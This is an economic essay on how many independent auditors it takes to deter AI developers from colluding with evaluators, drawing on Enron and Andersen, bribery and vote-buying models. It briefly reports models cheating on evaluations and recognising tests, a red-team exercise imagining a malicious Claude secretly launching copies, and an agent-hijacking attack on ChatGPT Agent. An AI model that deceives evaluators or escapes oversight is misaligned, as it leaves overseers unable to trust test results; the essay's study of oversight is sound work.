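# How Many Independent Auditors Are Needed to Deter Collusion in AI Oversight

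## What auditors of AI developers do, and what collusion with them means

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let outside organizations test some of those systems and report on how dangerous they are. Customers, insurers and governments rely on these reports because they cannot examine the systems themselves. As has long been true in financial auditing, the company benefits from a favorable report whether or not it is accurate, and it usually controls something the examiner wants. One remedy is to have several examiners assess the same question, so that the company would have to win over more than one of them. How many examiners are enough, or whether any number is, depends on quantities that we can identify and, with some guesswork, estimate.

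### Who the auditors are and what they report

Most private auditors are small non-profits with a speciality. METR studies what AI models can do on their own and what risks follow, Apollo Research looks mainly for deception by models, and SecureBio tests models' abilities in biology. The main government auditors are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commercial security companies also test developers' defences against ordinary break-ins, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consultancy Accenture would work inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, guessed that the dedicated organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff in total, with 21 to 50 at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo and over 100 technical staff at the UK institute.

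Auditors' reports mostly concern a model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, and increasingly its tendencies, such as whether it deceives its users. Some cover safeguards. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two previously unknown security flaws. In about half of their attempts, CAISI's team could take over the computer systems the agent was using by combining these flaws with a trick that hijacks the agent. OpenAI disclosed this in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), so developers do not always want bad findings buried. Reports on how a company as a whole uses AI internally and makes decisions are much rarer. For one of these, METR drew on a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he was asked to imagine he was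 a malicious version of Anthropic's model, Claude, and work out how to start running copies of it without anyone noticing.

Ordinary readers cannot repeat this work because it requires unreleased models, versions with the safeguards switched off, internal documents and interviews with staff. Some of the secrecy is reasonable, since a full description of a safeguard helps people who want to break it. But the terms on which auditors work are mostly private as well. Developers and auditors negotiate confidential contracts, and the public often sees only a few lines in a system card, the document a developer issues with a new model. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Readers therefore have to trust the auditor, and a developer might want to pay the auditor to abuse that trust.

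These bodies variously call their work evaluation, assessment or audit. Brundage and colleagues reserve "audit" for a rigorous examination with deep access to non-public information, but the distinction matters little for counting auditors. Here, an auditor is any outside person or body that checks an AI developer's systems or conduct and reports on them. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on audits of integrated AI systems, found that most of the audits in its sample had no external, independent auditor, although about two thirds of that sample were concepts or proposals.

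### What counts as collusion

A clean report lists no serious problem. It is false if the auditor knew of one or chose not to look. Collusion is an open or tacit understanding that an auditor will withhold or soften a finding in return for something the developer controls.

Bribery would count as collusion, but the pressures on record in AI are of other kinds, and the need for continued access is probably the most important. An organisation that studies unreleased models depends on developers to supply them, and developers mostly do so by choice. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no law that compels outside evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does ask its signatories for it, but signing is voluntary. Even METR, which takes no fees and is funded by donations, accepts model access and free computing from the companies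 it examines. It has disclosed that these benefits "incentivize a cordial relationship". The disclosure is evidence of an incentive, but not evidence that METR ever softened anything, and an auditor trying to hide its dependence would be unlikely to publish it. A hostile essay, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, goes further and describes evaluators as subordinates who in effect do the developers' publicity.

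The prospect of another contract can influence auditors who do charge in the same way. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn of assessors who come to rely on regular work from one company. That work need not be auditing. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites research showing that financial auditors tended to produce worse audits when clients had expressed willingness to buy other services from them in future. Accenture already had other business with Anthropic, promoting the use of its AI tools, when it took on the evaluation work.

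Private contracts settle what each party may publish, so a developer can also offer to let an auditor publish more in return for a gentler conclusion, or forbid disclosure altogether. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists auditors whose terms require them not to publicise shortcomings. Some contracts guard against such deals. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes terms between OpenAI and Apollo that let OpenAI ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

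The last items on the list are jobs and shares. People who can audit an AI developer are often people it would hire or used to employ, and former employees may hold equity they cannot quickly sell. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to hold no direct equity in the company they audit, but they do not propose excluding every shareholder from the team, because that might leave too few experts.

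The definition has to be this wide because some favours cost the developer much less than bribes. Bribing five auditors costs more than bribing one, but the developer can offer all five the prospect of continued access at almost no cost. A calculation that counted only cash would therefore overestimate the cost of collusion.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The best-documented case of these pressures comes from accounting. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 amid allegations of accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's largest accounting firms. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm had to judge arrangements it had helped design.

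In February 2001 Andersen's accountants met to discuss Enron, their client. According to documents described by Fox News (2015), they discussed the conflicts of interest of Andrew Fastow, who was earning money from a partnership while serving as Enron's chief financial officer. They also estimated that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year. They judged that the firm could manage the risks, and Andersen kept Enron as a client. In August Sherron Watkins, the Enron whistleblower, told Andersen officials that she had serious concerns about Enron's off-the-books deals.

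Enron's 25,000 employees lost their jobs and $2 billion in pension savings. Andersen also went out of business, and 28,000 people there lost their jobs, according to the Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight*. The firm gave up its accounting licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen* notes that the firm's reputation could not be saved.

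No one had to offer a bribe. The $100 million was a forecast that Andersen's own people made in a meeting, and they could act on it without saying anything to Enron. Whether they did is less certain than the usual account suggests. Koivula and Tlaie write that Andersen looked the other way so as not to upset a valuable client. But Rick Antle, an accounting professor at Yale, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was not yet enough information to say whether the fees had swayed the firm's judgement. He had no doubt about the incentive: "If you tell your client 'no' too many times, you don't have a client." The documents show that the firm considered the fees and the risks at the same meeting, but they don't prove that the fees decided the matter.

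Two features of the case bear on the number of auditors. First, Andersen stood to lose everything, and did, but this risk did not deter people who thought it was manageable. A penalty deters people only to the extent that they expect it to be imposed. Second, Andersen was the only auditor reporting, so it did not have to worry that another firm with the same papers would reach a different conclusion and publish it.

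### Error and lack of access are different problems

A clean report can be wrong without any collusion. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on evaluations and learn to recognise when someone is testing them. An auditor misled in this way has made an honest mistake. More auditors help with honest mistakes to the extent that the mistakes are independent. For example, if two auditors would each miss a given flaw one time in five (an invented figure), and their misses are independent, both would miss it one time in twenty-five. But if the model recognises every test that either auditor uses and hides the flaw, adding the second auditor does not make the flaw more likely to be found.

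Adding auditors does even less to fix a lack of access. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release but gave it only four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Ten laboratories given the same four days would mostly miss the same problems, so the remedy is more time. Much of the criticism of OpenAI's newer assessment programme in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also concerns limits on access, such as OpenAI's control over which staff the assessors may talk to. These complaints are serious, but they are not evidence that any assessor has agreed to keep quiet.

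Extra auditors help prevent collusion in a different way, by giving the developer more people to satisfy and more people who might reveal it. They help even if they are no cleverer than the first auditor and see nothing that it did not.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. If an auditor accepts terms that make an adequate audit impossible, says nothing about them and signs a clean report to keep the client, it has chosen not to look, and its report is false in the sense given above. SecureBio, by contrast, disclosed that it had only four days, so readers can discount its findings accordingly. Whether the auditor discloses such limits is a reasonable working test, though a developer that can forbid disclosure can make the test unreliable.

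### How many auditors, and on what

The panel is the group of auditors who examine the same claim in one audit. The pool is all the qualified auditors who could serve on a panel. A large pool makes it easier to replace an auditor who has grown too close to a developer, but only members of the panel can contradict one another about a particular claim. Auditors hired by the same developer do not necessarily form a panel. OpenAI engaged four assessors in November 2026, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they have largely different assignments, so the panel for a given claim may be a single auditor.

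A panel also needs a decision rule, which turns several reports into one outcome. Under the rule that one alarm is enough, a single adverse report blocks a clean outcome, so the developer must silence every auditor. Under majority rule, the outcome is the one that more than half of the auditors report. Under the rule that one clean report is enough, the developer needs only one friendly auditor, and each auditor added to the panel gives it another chance of finding one.

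The question is then this: what is the smallest panel at which the developer expects to lose by colluding? Write V for what a false clean report is worth to the developer. For a panel of n auditors, let s be the chance that an attempt at collusion produces a clean outcome, c what the attempt costs in money and favours, e the chance that it comes to light, and L what the developer loses if it does. For a developer that goes by averages, the attempt pays when

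sV > c + eL

and the number sought is the smallest n at which the right-hand side is the larger. The panel's size acts through s, c and e, and the decision rule governs how. Heavier penalties raise L and so bring the number down. Correlation, the degree to which auditors fail together more often than chance would have it, pushes the number up, because one threat to withdraw access may silence several auditors who all depend on it. Under some combinations no panel is large enough.

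No published source appears to give the number of auditors needed to deter collusion in AI oversight. Brundage and colleagues come closest, with a scale of four levels of assurance. At the third level, they ask for "multiple" accredited auditors and assume that at least one is honest and competent, but they list collusion among several parties as something an audit at this level may miss. At the fourth, they ask for several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies. They do not say how many auditors it would take to safely assume that at least one is honest. They say only that the size of the auditor pool depends on factors such as the number of clients and audits and the supply of qualified people.

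In an invented example, a false clean report on a model ready for sale is worth $200 million to its developer. Audit fees are far smaller. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit at their lowest level. The developer could pay a lone auditor $60 million, a hundred times the top of that range, and still be $140 million ahead if nobody found out.

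## Pricing a false clean report with one auditor

The developer in the invented example could afford to pay a lone auditor $60 million, but it has no reason to pay more than the auditor would accept. An auditor's price of silence is the smallest payment that would make a false clean report worth more to it than reporting the truth. For a single auditor, this price can be calculated in one line of algebra. Economists have studied its implications since the 1970s, mostly for police officers, tax inspectors and company accountants.

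### The condition for one auditor

Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and the developer offers it something worth b to keep quiet. If the auditor accepts, it gets b, but with probability q the collusion comes to light and costs the auditor L. On average, then, silence is worth b − qL. If the auditor reports the problem instead, it earns a reward R, which could be a bounty from a regulator or just new clients who admire its candour. An auditor that goes by averages accepts when b − qL is greater than R, so

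price of silence = qL + R

The previous section used L for the developer's loss from exposure. From here on, L is the auditor's loss and D is the developer's.

The developer can pay this price out of its gain G, which is the value V of the false clean report minus qD, the developer's own average loss from exposure. Collusion is profitable whenever G exceeds the price of silence. For simplicity, we set D to zero for now, so G is the full $200 million.

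If collusion has a 25% chance of being exposed, exposure costs the auditor $40 million, and the auditor gets no reward for reporting problems, its price for staying silent is 0.25 × $40 million, or $10 million. After paying that, the developer is $190 million ahead. A $30 million reward for reporting the problem raises the price to $40 million, which still leaves the developer $160 million ahead. The table adds a few variations, all with invented figures.

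| q | L | R | Price of silence | Does collusion pay if G is $200m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $40m | 0 | $10m | Yes |
| 0.25 | $40m | $30m | $40m | Yes |
| 0.25 | $80m | 0 | $20m | Yes |
| 1 | $40m | 0 | $40m | Yes |
| 0.25 | $800m | 0 | $200m | No |
| 0.25 | $40m | $190m | $200m | No |

An extra dollar of reward raises the price of a false report by a dollar, but an extra dollar of penalty raises it by only 25 cents, because the auditor expects to pay the penalty only one time in four. Better detection alone would not prevent collusion, because even if exposure were certain, the developer could cover the auditor's whole $40 million loss and keep $160 million.

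Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, derive a similar condition for an official who catches an offender. They assume the official has to return the bribe if it is discovered, and so keeps it only with probability 1 − q. The price then becomes (R + qL)/(1 − q), which in the invented example is about $13 million without the reward and $53 million with it. This higher price doesn't prevent any deals, because the developer gets the bribe back whenever the auditor has to return it, and so can afford to offer more. With or without the refund, a deal is possible whenever V exceeds R + q(L + D). The formula without the refund probably suits AI auditing better, since an auditor can't return a bribe such as a year of access to unreleased models.

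The price of silence is the least the auditor would accept. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the two sides divide the surplus according to their bargaining power, and an even split in the example would give the auditor $105 million. A small non-profit that depends on the developer's models would probably get much less. The split affects how much each side gains from collusion, but not whether collusion is profitable.

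If an adverse report would end the auditor's access to the developer's models, and continued access is worth $12 million to the auditor (another invented figure), access alone covers the $10 million price of a false clean report.

### Why a flat fee is not enough

Paying auditors the same whatever they find is a natural way to keep them honest. Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), a working paper for an article published in 1986, explains why this should work and why it may not. In its model, a principal wants work done, an agent does it with effort the principal cannot see, and a supervisor learns something about that effort and reports on it. In AI oversight, the principal would be the public or a regulator, the agent would be the developer, and the supervisor would be the auditor.

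If the principal can observe every payment among the three, a constant salary is enough to get all of the supervisor's information. The supervisor earns the same for any report, so he gains nothing by lying.

Hidden payments undo this. Tirole describes an engineer who samples the pieces a worker has made and reports how many are faulty. The principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. If he pays less when the engineer reports more faults, the engineer and the worker do better by under-reporting and sharing the extra money. The principal then learns nothing from the reports, however he sets the pay, and might as well not hire the engineer. In the formula above, q is zero because nothing can expose the lie, and R is zero because nobody pays the engineer for the truth, so the price of silence is also zero.

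This result depends on the principal never learning anything about quality. Tirole points out that if the principal can observe some outcome that varies with quality, he can make the supervisor's pay depend on it, and the supervisor becomes useful again. For an AI model, the obvious outcome is what happens after release, but this is least informative about rare and severe dangers. If nobody uses a model to build a weapon in its first year, the auditor may have been right that the model was safe, or may have suppressed a finding and been lucky.

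### What the developer gains

Most of G comes from an earlier launch and avoided liability. The invented $200 million could consist of $150 million from launching three months sooner, at $50 million a month, and $50 million in damages and repairs that the developer hopes to avoid. Both are hard to estimate for a real model. Customers might wait out a three-month delay, in which case the developer loses little, or they might sign with a rival and stay there. The length of the delay is also uncertain, because the developer may not know how to fix the problem. Liability depends on whether the flaw harms anyone and whether a court attributes the harm to the flaw. If the collusion comes out, the false report could also increase the damages, and that increase belongs in D.

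The gain also depends on how other people react to the report, so a developer will pay more to corrupt an audit when the result has greater consequences. A developer gains little by suppressing an adverse report that customers and regulators would ignore. But if the law forbids the release of any model that fails its audit, a false clean report is worth as much as the launch itself.

Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, model shareholders who use an auditor's reports to write a contract with a manager who knows more about the business than they do. The audit is imperfect, which lets the auditor and the manager collude. Auditors are worth having only if they have good information and the manager has a lot to lose. But raising the manager's punishment also raises the bribe he may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. They conclude that the harshest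 possible deterrence is undesirable even when auditing is free and punishments have no upper limit.

Suppose the regulator in the invented example adds a $300 million fine for failing an audit. V rises to $500 million, while the auditor's price stays at $10 million. To prevent collusion by rewards alone, the regulator would have to pay $490 million for an adverse report instead of $190 million.

Penalties on developers can still help deter collusion. A fine for failing an audit raises V, but a fine for corrupting one raises D, which makes collusion less attractive. If exposure cost the developer $400 million, G would fall from $200 million to $100 million. At $760 million, G would equal the auditor's $10 million price and collusion would no longer be profitable. Rules that treat a bad finding and a suppressed finding as the same offence lose this advantage.

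Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract in the model may send in external auditors at random. *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) acknowledges that the external auditor's honesty is an assumption. AI regulators may not be able to rely on that assumption, because in AI it is the external auditors' honesty that is in question.

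### What the auditor stands to lose

An auditor's expected loss depends on both q and L. For collusion to come to light, the problem has to surface, and then somebody has to show that the auditor knew about it or chose not to look. If each happened half the time, q would be 0.25, as in the example. The second step may be the harder one in AI, because a dishonest auditor can claim that the model recognised the tests and fooled the auditor. As with Arthur Andersen, deterrence depends on the auditor's own estimate of q, which may be too low.

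L consists mainly of fees, reputation and, where the law requires a licence to practise, the licence. Fees probably contribute less than one might expect. At $600,000 an audit, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range, an auditor would need about 67 audits to take in $40 million. Its staff could also earn much of that money elsewhere, and only the difference counts as a loss. Reputation is harder to price. A specialist non-profit might not survive a proven cover-up, but its whole budget may be far below the $800 million that the example requires. A large consultancy could in principle lose that much, but only if clients in its other lines of business left because of one AI audit. It may also have more business with the developer to protect.

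Individual people decide whether to soften a finding, and the person responsible may have moved to another job, perhaps at the developer, before anyone finds out. That person's own L could be close to zero even when the organisation's is large.

One way to raise L is to make the job worth keeping. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, consider a government that sets an enforcer's wages in two successive periods, knowing what a bribe is worth to him and how likely he is to get caught. The government can deter bribery by paying him more than he could earn elsewhere and dismissing him if it catches him. Suppose the bribe is $1,000, the chance of detection is one in four, and the enforcer keeps the money even if caught. In the final period, when he has no future wages to lose, the job must pay at least $4,000 more than his next best option.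 In the earlier period, the prospect of losing that later premium provides much of the deterrence, so the early premium can be smaller. Because these premiums make the job attractive, the government can charge an entrance fee to recover some of the cost.

*Restricted competition as a reward for public service* (1989) applies similar reasoning to auditors. It models taxpayers, auditors and a government that lets auditors earn excess profits and threatens to revoke the licences of those who abet tax evasion. In the model, the government can keep taxpayers honest while auditing few of them. Excess profits depend on limited competition, so adding auditors may weaken the threat by leaving each of them with less to lose.

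These schemes seem much better suited to police officers than to AI auditors. If deterring a $1,000 bribe requires a $4,000 premium, deterring a $200 million bribe requires $800 million. The premium's effect also depends on who pays it. Becker and Stigler's enforcer fears dismissal by a government that wants the truth. If the developer hires the auditor and can replace it, well-paid work gives the auditor more reason to keep the developer happy, as Andersen had with Enron.

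### Paying for bad news

If penalties can't be made large enough, the principal can raise the reward R instead. With one auditor, R has to cover nearly the whole difference between the developer's gain and the auditor's expected penalty. Kofman and Lawarrée call the extreme case a "bounty-hunter" scheme. The audited party will pay up to everything it stands to lose, so the principal has to match that amount, and the auditor collects all the money the audit was supposed to save. Kofman and Lawarrée introduce a second supervisor to avoid this expense.

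Becker and Stigler suggest a related remedy in which enforcers join victims in claiming compensation and receive a share of what the offender pays. *The Private Enforcement of Law* replies that private enforcement is clearly preferable in fewer areas than they believe. The remedy is also harder to apply to AI, because an audit before release ideally finds the problem before there are any victims, which leaves no compensation to share.

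Large rewards also tempt auditors to report problems that don't exist. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, an enforcer gains by framing an innocent person when the reward R exceeds qL/(1 − q), where q is now the chance of being caught framing someone and L is the resulting loss. If we reuse the invented figures of 0.25 and $40 million, any reward above about $13 million makes a false alarm profitable. The $30 million reward is well above that. To deter false alarms at that reward, somebody would have to expose at least 43% of them, and at the $190 million reward, 83%.

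An auditor who can credibly threaten a false alarm can also demand money from an innocent developer for not raising one. Polinsky and Shavell find that the best reward is either just low enough to prevent framing or just high enough to prevent bribery, which in the example means about $13 million or $190 million. Some extortion continues at the higher figure. Using their own model, Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008) argue instead in *Bribery vs. extortion* that it can be right to allow some bribery, because preventing it could encourage extortion, but never right to tolerate extortion.

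How serious this is for AI depends on the kind of finding. If an auditor reports a security flaw together with working code that exploits it, the developer can check the claim by running the code. A report that a model seems inclined to deceive people is easier to exaggerate and harder to rebut, so large rewards look safer for security flaws that come with working code.

### When preventing collusion costs too much

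Some deterrence remains when an auditor is corrupt, because the developer still has to pay a bribe. In a numerical example from Polinsky and Shavell, offenders pay a $7,000 bribe instead of a $10,000 fine. Innocent people also face extortion, which makes obeying the law less attractive. Together, these effects lower the gain needed to make an offence worthwhile from $1,100 to $539. This is a large loss of deterrence, but whether to prevent it depends on the cost of doing so.

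Kofman and Lawarrée (1996) argue in *On the optimality of allowing collusion* that allowing collusion is sometimes better than paying to prevent it. In their model, the principal cannot tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so a reward large enough to keep dishonest auditors truthful also goes to honest ones, who would have reported the problem without it. Allowing collusion saves that money but lets dishonest auditors weaken the threat of punishment. Kofman and Lawarrée find that allowing collusion is always the better choice when the punishment is high enough.

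We can see why by adding two invented figures to the example. Suppose safety work before the audit would cost the developer $60 million, and six auditors in ten would report any offer. The other four are corruptible, meaning they would collude if offered enough. A developer that skips the work has a 60% chance of meeting an honest auditor and losing $200 million, an average loss of $120 million even before it pays any bribes. It does better to spend the $60 million, so the regulator gets the safety work without offering a $190 million reward.

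The argument relies on honest auditors being reasonably common and on the developer not knowing in advance which ones they are. If the developer can choose its auditor and has a good idea of who is corruptible, the 60% chance disappears. The argument also works only for problems that the developer could have avoided. Some dangerous capabilities surprise the company that trained the model, and no threat of punishment would have made it fix them beforehand. If the auditor finds one and falsely reports that the model is clean, the model is released with the problem in it. A tax authority can tolerate a few corrupt inspectors because it cares about total revenue, but a single false report about a sufficiently dangerous model might be unacceptable.

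The analysis so far assumes that the audit always takes place. Khalil and Lawarrée (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, drop this assumption and let the principal decide on an audit only when the time comes. In their model, the cost of collusion is the risk of later detection, much like qL here. If the auditor's independence is easy enough to compromise, the auditor can be useless, and even very stiff sanctions on fraud will not make auditing worthwhile. The principal does not want to pay for an audit whose result the audited party can buy. The audited party therefore expects no audit, so the sanctions don't deter it.

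A law requiring an audit before every release would weaken the assumption behind this result, since the regulator could no longer save money by skipping the audit. But it would not raise the auditor's price, so the developer could still buy the compulsory report for $10 million. Khalil and Lawarrée also draw on their model to argue for penalising chief executives when audit fraud occurs, which here means raising D, and for using independent external auditors. The second recommendation is of little help to a regulator that can't tell which of the available auditors are independent.

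## Choosing the decision rule and calculating the number

If the developer can afford to bribe one auditor, a regulator can require several, so that the developer has to bribe more than one. How much this helps depends on the decision rule and on whether every auditor has a price or some would report any offer. These two assumptions about auditors give very different numbers, so we calculate them separately. Both calculations treat the auditors as independent, and correlation between them would raise the number needed.

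### If every auditor has a price

In the price model, any auditor will sign a false clean report for its price of silence, qL + R. If one alarm is enough, the developer has to pay all n auditors, so collusion stops paying when

n(qL + R) > G

In the invented example, the developer's gain G is $200 million. If each auditor can be bribed for $10 million, the developer would break even by bribing 20, so 21 auditors are needed to deter it. A $30 million reward raises the bribe to $40 million each, and six auditors are then enough.

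Under majority rule, the developer has to bribe just over half the panel. Collusion still becomes too expensive only when the developer must bribe six auditors at $40 million each, so the panel needs 11 members if we keep it odd to avoid ties. If one clean report is enough, the developer needs to bribe only one auditor, so no panel size deters collusion.

| Decision rule | Auditors the developer must pay | Panel needed at $10m each | Panel needed at $40m each |
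|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm is enough | All | 21 | 6 |
| A majority decides | More than half | 41 | 11 |
| One clean report is enough | One | No number works | No number works |

*All figures are invented.*

Each extra auditor saves the regulator only $10 million in total rewards, the amount that auditor expects to lose from exposure. A lone auditor needs a reward of just over $190 million, while six need a little over $23 million each, or about $140 million if all six report the problem. The greater benefit of using several auditors is that each reward is smaller. With one auditor, no reward could prevent both bribery and invented problems. Nine auditors with a reward of $13 million each would prevent both, because that is about the most a reward can be without encouraging invented problems, and the developer would have to pay $207 million to silence all nine.

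These numbers assume that the developer bears the full cost of what it gives the auditors, which is not true of continued access. If each auditor would lose access worth $12 million by reporting the problem, as before, auditors whose price is $10 million will keep quiet without being paid, and even a panel of a thousand would not deter the developer. If their price is $40 million, the developer has to pay each auditor only the remaining $28 million, so the panel has to grow from six to eight. Guaranteeing the auditors access whatever they find would bring the number back to six.

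The formula also holds q, the chance of exposure, fixed as the developer corrupts more auditors, but q probably rises. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models academic reviewers who trade favours. In that model, the chance of detection grows steadily with the number of partners a reviewer has, because a larger ring leaves a clearer pattern. If each additional corrupt auditor added five percentage points to the 25% chance in our example, nine auditors would be enough without any reward, instead of 21. The five-point figure is a guess, though. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that a conspiracy of a few thousand people would give itself away within decades, which suggests that loose talk among nine auditors adds little to q. An increase that large would have to come from investigators who look for suspicious payments and contacts.

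### If some auditors would report any offer

The type model assumes that each auditor is corruptible with probability p, and that the rest would report the developer's offer. A reported offer costs the developer F in fines, legal fees and lost trust, and ends its hope of a clean outcome. If one alarm is enough, the developer succeeds only when all n auditors are corruptible, which has probability pⁿ. Leaving out the bribes themselves, it can expect to make

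pⁿG − (1 − pⁿ)F

This is negative, and collusion doesn't pay, when pⁿ is below F/(F + G).

Suppose one auditor in five is corruptible and a reported offer costs the developer $2 million. The threshold is 2/202, or just under 1%. Two auditors would both be corruptible 4% of the time, which is above the threshold, but three would all be corruptible only 0.8% of the time, so three are enough. If a reported offer costs $20 million, the threshold rises to about 9% and two auditors are enough. The table gives the number for other invented values, with G still at $200 million.

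| Share of auditors who are corruptible (p) | F = $2m | F = $20m | F = $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 11 | 4 |

These numbers are mostly much smaller than those in the price model, and they grow more slowly as the stakes rise. If the false clean report were worth $2 billion instead of $200 million, the price model would require 201 auditors at $10 million each, or 51 at $40 million. With p at 0.2 and F at $2 million, the type model would require five instead of three. This is because each new auditor adds a fixed amount to what the developer must pay in the price model, but divides the developer's chance of success by five in the type model.

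Under majority rule, the developer needs to approach only just over half the panel, which means two auditors on a panel of three and three on a panel of five. If one clean report is enough, the developer can try the auditors in turn until one accepts. Auditor shopping, where a developer looks for a favourable report, works the same way. Each refusal would cost the developer $2 million, and it would face four refusals on average, or $8 million, before it found a corruptible auditor. The chance that at least one auditor is corruptible is 49% on a panel of three and 89% on a panel of ten.

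Which model fits depends largely on how the developer makes its offer. If the developer explicitly offers money, an honest auditor can report the offer, and the developer then pays F. But if it only hints that friendly auditors get early access, there is no offer to report and F is close to zero. If F is exactly zero, the developer always expects to gain by trying, because pⁿ never reaches zero. Even if the panel doesn't deter the developer at all, it could still protect the public fairly well, because honest auditors would publish what they found. With p at 0.2, a panel of three would produce a false clean outcome in less than 1% of attempts.

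The type model also depends heavily on p, which is hard to estimate because corruptible auditors have an incentive to look honest. Someone who thinks that nearly all organisations would collude if their survival were at stake should put p close to one, and the type model then gives no assurance that a panel will deter collusion. The price model doesn't assume that any auditors are honest, so it gives the safer number. If both models are partly true, and corruptible auditors also charge for their silence, a panel that is large enough under either model will deter the developer.

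### Drawing the panel from a pool

The type model treats each auditor as an independent random draw. In practice, a panel comes from a limited pool, so the number of corruptible auditors on it depends on how many the pool contains and who selects the panel.

Suppose that three of the ten qualified auditors are corruptible and a regulator draws a panel of three at random. Only one of the 120 possible panels consists entirely of corruptible auditors, so the probability of drawing it is 0.83%. This is just below the 1% threshold for F = $2 million, so three auditors would again be enough. If each auditor had a separate 30% chance of being corruptible, the probability would be 2.7%. It is lower with the fixed pool because each corruptible auditor drawn leaves fewer in the pool. A panel of four would always include at least one auditor who is not corruptible, since the pool has only three who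 are.

Majority rule loses most of this protection. At least two of the three auditors are corruptible in 22 of the 120 panels, or 18%.

If the developer picks the panel and knows which three auditors are corruptible, it can pick those three, and the draw protects nobody. If it can't pick the panel, it can still wait until all three are drawn and make no offers otherwise, so it never has to pay F. The penalty then deters nothing, and the public's only protection is the draw, which selects those three in one audit out of 120. Over 40 audits, the chance that this happens at least once is about 28%. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm one false clean report could do.

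Designers of blockchains, which are networks of computers that keep a shared record, have worked on the same problem. They assign records to committees of computers and assume that an attacker controls some of the network. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) calculates how large a random committee must be to keep the chance of failure below about one in a million when the attacker controls 25% of the computers. The committee needs more than 600 members if a third of them can break it, but 80 are enough if it takes half. By the same arithmetic, ten would be enough if the attacker needed every member.

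*Biscotti* (2018), a system in which computers train a machine-learning model together, needs a committee of 26 to guard against an attacker with 30% of the stake gaining a majority. If the attacker had to control every member, a committee of six would meet the strictest failure limit it considers, one in a thousand. Blockchain designers avoid requiring every member to agree because a single faulty computer could then stop the network. The one-alarm rule gives audits a similar weakness, since a single mistaken auditor can raise a false alarm.

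### Why majorities can be cheap to buy

The price model assumes that a developer facing 11 auditors under majority rule must pay six of them in full. Economists who study vote buying have found ways for a buyer to pay much less.

Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1994), in *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, try to explain why legislators sell valuable laws for so little. In their example, a lobbyist wants five legislators to pass a statute worth 14 to him. Each legislator loses 10 if the statute passes, however he voted, because voters blame the whole legislature. If he votes for it and it fails, he loses 5. A single ruler would refuse the lobbyist, because he would bear the whole loss of 50 himself. A legislator who expects his colleagues to refuse will want at least 5, and three votes at that price cost 15, more than the statute is worth. But a legislator who expects his colleagues to accept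 will lose 10 anyway, so he might as well sell his vote for almost nothing. The outcome depends on what each legislator expects the others to do, so the lobbyist does best by spending his money on shaping those expectations. If the statute is worth 80 to him, it passes for next to nothing in the only equilibrium, an outcome in which nobody would gain by acting differently.

The American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, discussed in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, may have tried this on a real jury. According to a witness, he tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the jury.

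Rasmusen and Ramseyer predict that larger legislatures will take smaller bribes, because their members find it harder to coordinate. They extend the argument to favours that any one legislator can grant, where legislators compete and drive the price down. If one clean report were enough, auditors would compete in the same way, so adding more of them could make collusion cheaper.

Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, shows that the buyer need not rely on expectations if it can make payment depend on whether a vote is decisive. Suppose a builder needs two of three neighbours to approve a project that all of them would hate. He offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. Voting yes leaves each neighbour a penny better off whether or not the vote is decisive, so all three vote yes. The project would have passed with any two of those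 votes, so none was decisive and the builder pays only three pennies. The scheme works on committees of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity.

Auditors are better protected than the neighbours, because some of an auditor's losses follow from its own report. If a false clean report is discovered, the auditor that signed it may lose its clients even if the panel would have reached the same outcome without its vote. Dal Bó finds that the buyer must then pay for these personal losses. It will either compensate a bare majority in full, or compensate the whole panel for personal losses alone and promise to cover their other losses only if their votes are decisive, whichever is cheaper.

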